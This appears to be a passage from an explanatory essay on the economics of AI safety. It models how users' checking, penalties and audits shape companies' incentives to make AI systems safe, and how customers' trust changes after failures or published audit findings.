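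The companies' incentives depend on how many users check. Suppose that in each round a company earns $4 per user, safety costs $1 per user, and the penalty for an unsafe system is $0.50 per user. A safe company makes $3 per round from each user. An unsafe one makes $3.50 per round from a user who never checks. A user who checks leaves after the first round, so the unsafe company makes $3.50 only once, which averages $0.35 per round over ten rounds. If more than about 16% of users check, safety is more profitable.

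Checking wastes money when a user's supplier is safe. Users who never check do slightly better, others copy them, and the share of checkers can fall below 16%. Companies then profit from neglecting safety, even though each user's decision to stop checking was reasonable by itself.

In the long run, the model leads to one of three outcomes: AI systems are unsafe and people avoid them, they are unsafe but widely used, or they are safe and widely used. Two conditions favour the third outcome. First, the penalty has to exceed the extra cost of safety. With a penalty of $1.50, an unsafe company would make only $2.50 even from a user who never checks. Second, checking has to be cheap enough for users to do it at least occasionally. Otherwise people may never try the systems at all, and a company with no users loses whatever it spends on safety.

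Audits could help with both conditions, because a clear public report makes checking easier and a finding can lead to a penalty. But an audit could also do harm if customers see that a system has passed and stop checking it themselves. The model can't show which effect would be larger, because it doesn't include auditors as separate players and assumes that users always see the truth when they check. It is also a theory about incentives and uses no data on real customers.

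There is little direct evidence that assurance makes people less careful. In the experiment on bacterial infestations, certification made people only slightly less vigilant, and it had no direct effect once they had used the system. On eBay, hardly anyone read the detailed ratings. When customers check so little, a label can't reduce their checking by much, and the incentive to make systems safe has to come from auditors, regulators or a few demanding business buyers.

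### Trust after a failure or a bad report

When an audited system fails, customers learn about both the system and the audit. The bacteria experiment suggested that people are more disappointed by a bad system if it was certified. This reaction is reasonable, because a label means little if the certifier often passes bad systems. Customers should then think less of the certifier's other clients too, so a careless auditor can harm honest suppliers that use the same label.

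In the model by Bashir and colleagues, occasional checkers who find a fault go back to checking every time. Other users give up after several bad results and look again only now and then. If they look in one round out of ten, they take ten rounds on average to notice that the company has repaired its system. Such customers could stay away from the shop for months after it has fixed the refund agent. A published retest could bring them back sooner if they still believe the auditor.

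Whether a report of faults raises or lowers trust should depend on what customers expected. Suppose the auditor reports 14 wrongful refusals among 400, or 3.5%. A shopper who had assumed that the agent never made mistakes should trust it less, while one who had assumed that it wrongly refused one customer in ten should trust it more.

Bad results also make good ones more informative. By Edelman's rule, a certifier that passes every applicant gives customers no information, however thorough its paperwork. TRUSTe's record on complaints should have worried its users more than a few published failures would have. The shop may still struggle to explain to customers why an auditor who found 14 mistakes deserves more confidence than a rival's auditor who found none.
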